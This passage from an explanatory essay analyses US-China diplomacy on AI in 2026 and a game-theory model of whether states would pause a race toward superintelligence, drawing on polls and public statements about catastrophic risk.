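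The companies' willingness to accept audits is also weak evidence of which game they are playing. In every game in the table, a firm would sign a voluntary promise that required it to give up almost nothing. A promise that required a substantial sacrifice, or that outsiders could easily check, would be better evidence.

### Washington and Beijing

Any agreement between American companies leaves out China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Such links reduce the danger from misunderstandings without requiring either side to give up anything in the race. Trump went no further at that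 point, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2 October 2026).

The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

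If the two governments mean what they said about human control, each thinks losing that control would be bad for itself. That is some evidence against a strictly competitive race, but it doesn't show that either would slow down to avoid that outcome. Reagan and Gorbachev at least agreed on a joint text, and less than three years later inspectors were watching missiles being destroyed. Nothing the two governments announced in 2026 would let either check how fast the other is developing AI.

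Trump's reluctance to cooperate on safety is just as ambiguous. He may think the prize outweighs the danger, or that the danger is small. He may also fear disaster but expect China to cheat, or he may be holding out for a better bargain.

### Is the fear growing?

Roussel and colleagues argue that C, the cost that states in their model attach to uncontrolled superintelligence, is rising in the real world. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that year comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. The Biden administration then ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain, and several countries set up AI safety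 institutes.

The summer's incidents and the letters that followed have probably raised concern further since the paper came out in May. But none of these indicators measures C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. Events that make AI look more dangerous also make it look more powerful. If a government comes to see a catastrophe as twice as harmful and a safe win as twice as valuable, C stays the same.

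Many of the indicators also concern how likely a disaster is rather than how bad it would be. A higher probability also favours a pause, but through a different part of the model. With two evenly matched states, a winner-take-all prize and σ at 0.1, doubling the risk from racing from 15% to 30% lowers the C at which each would join a pause from about 1.6 to 0.6. A poll on whether people are worried can't separate a change in probability from a change in severity, or show whether either threshold is near.

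Public concern may not reach the people who make the decision, either. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state is not a single player, and that a party facing an election may choose policies that go against the country's long-term interests. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. That October, polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable.
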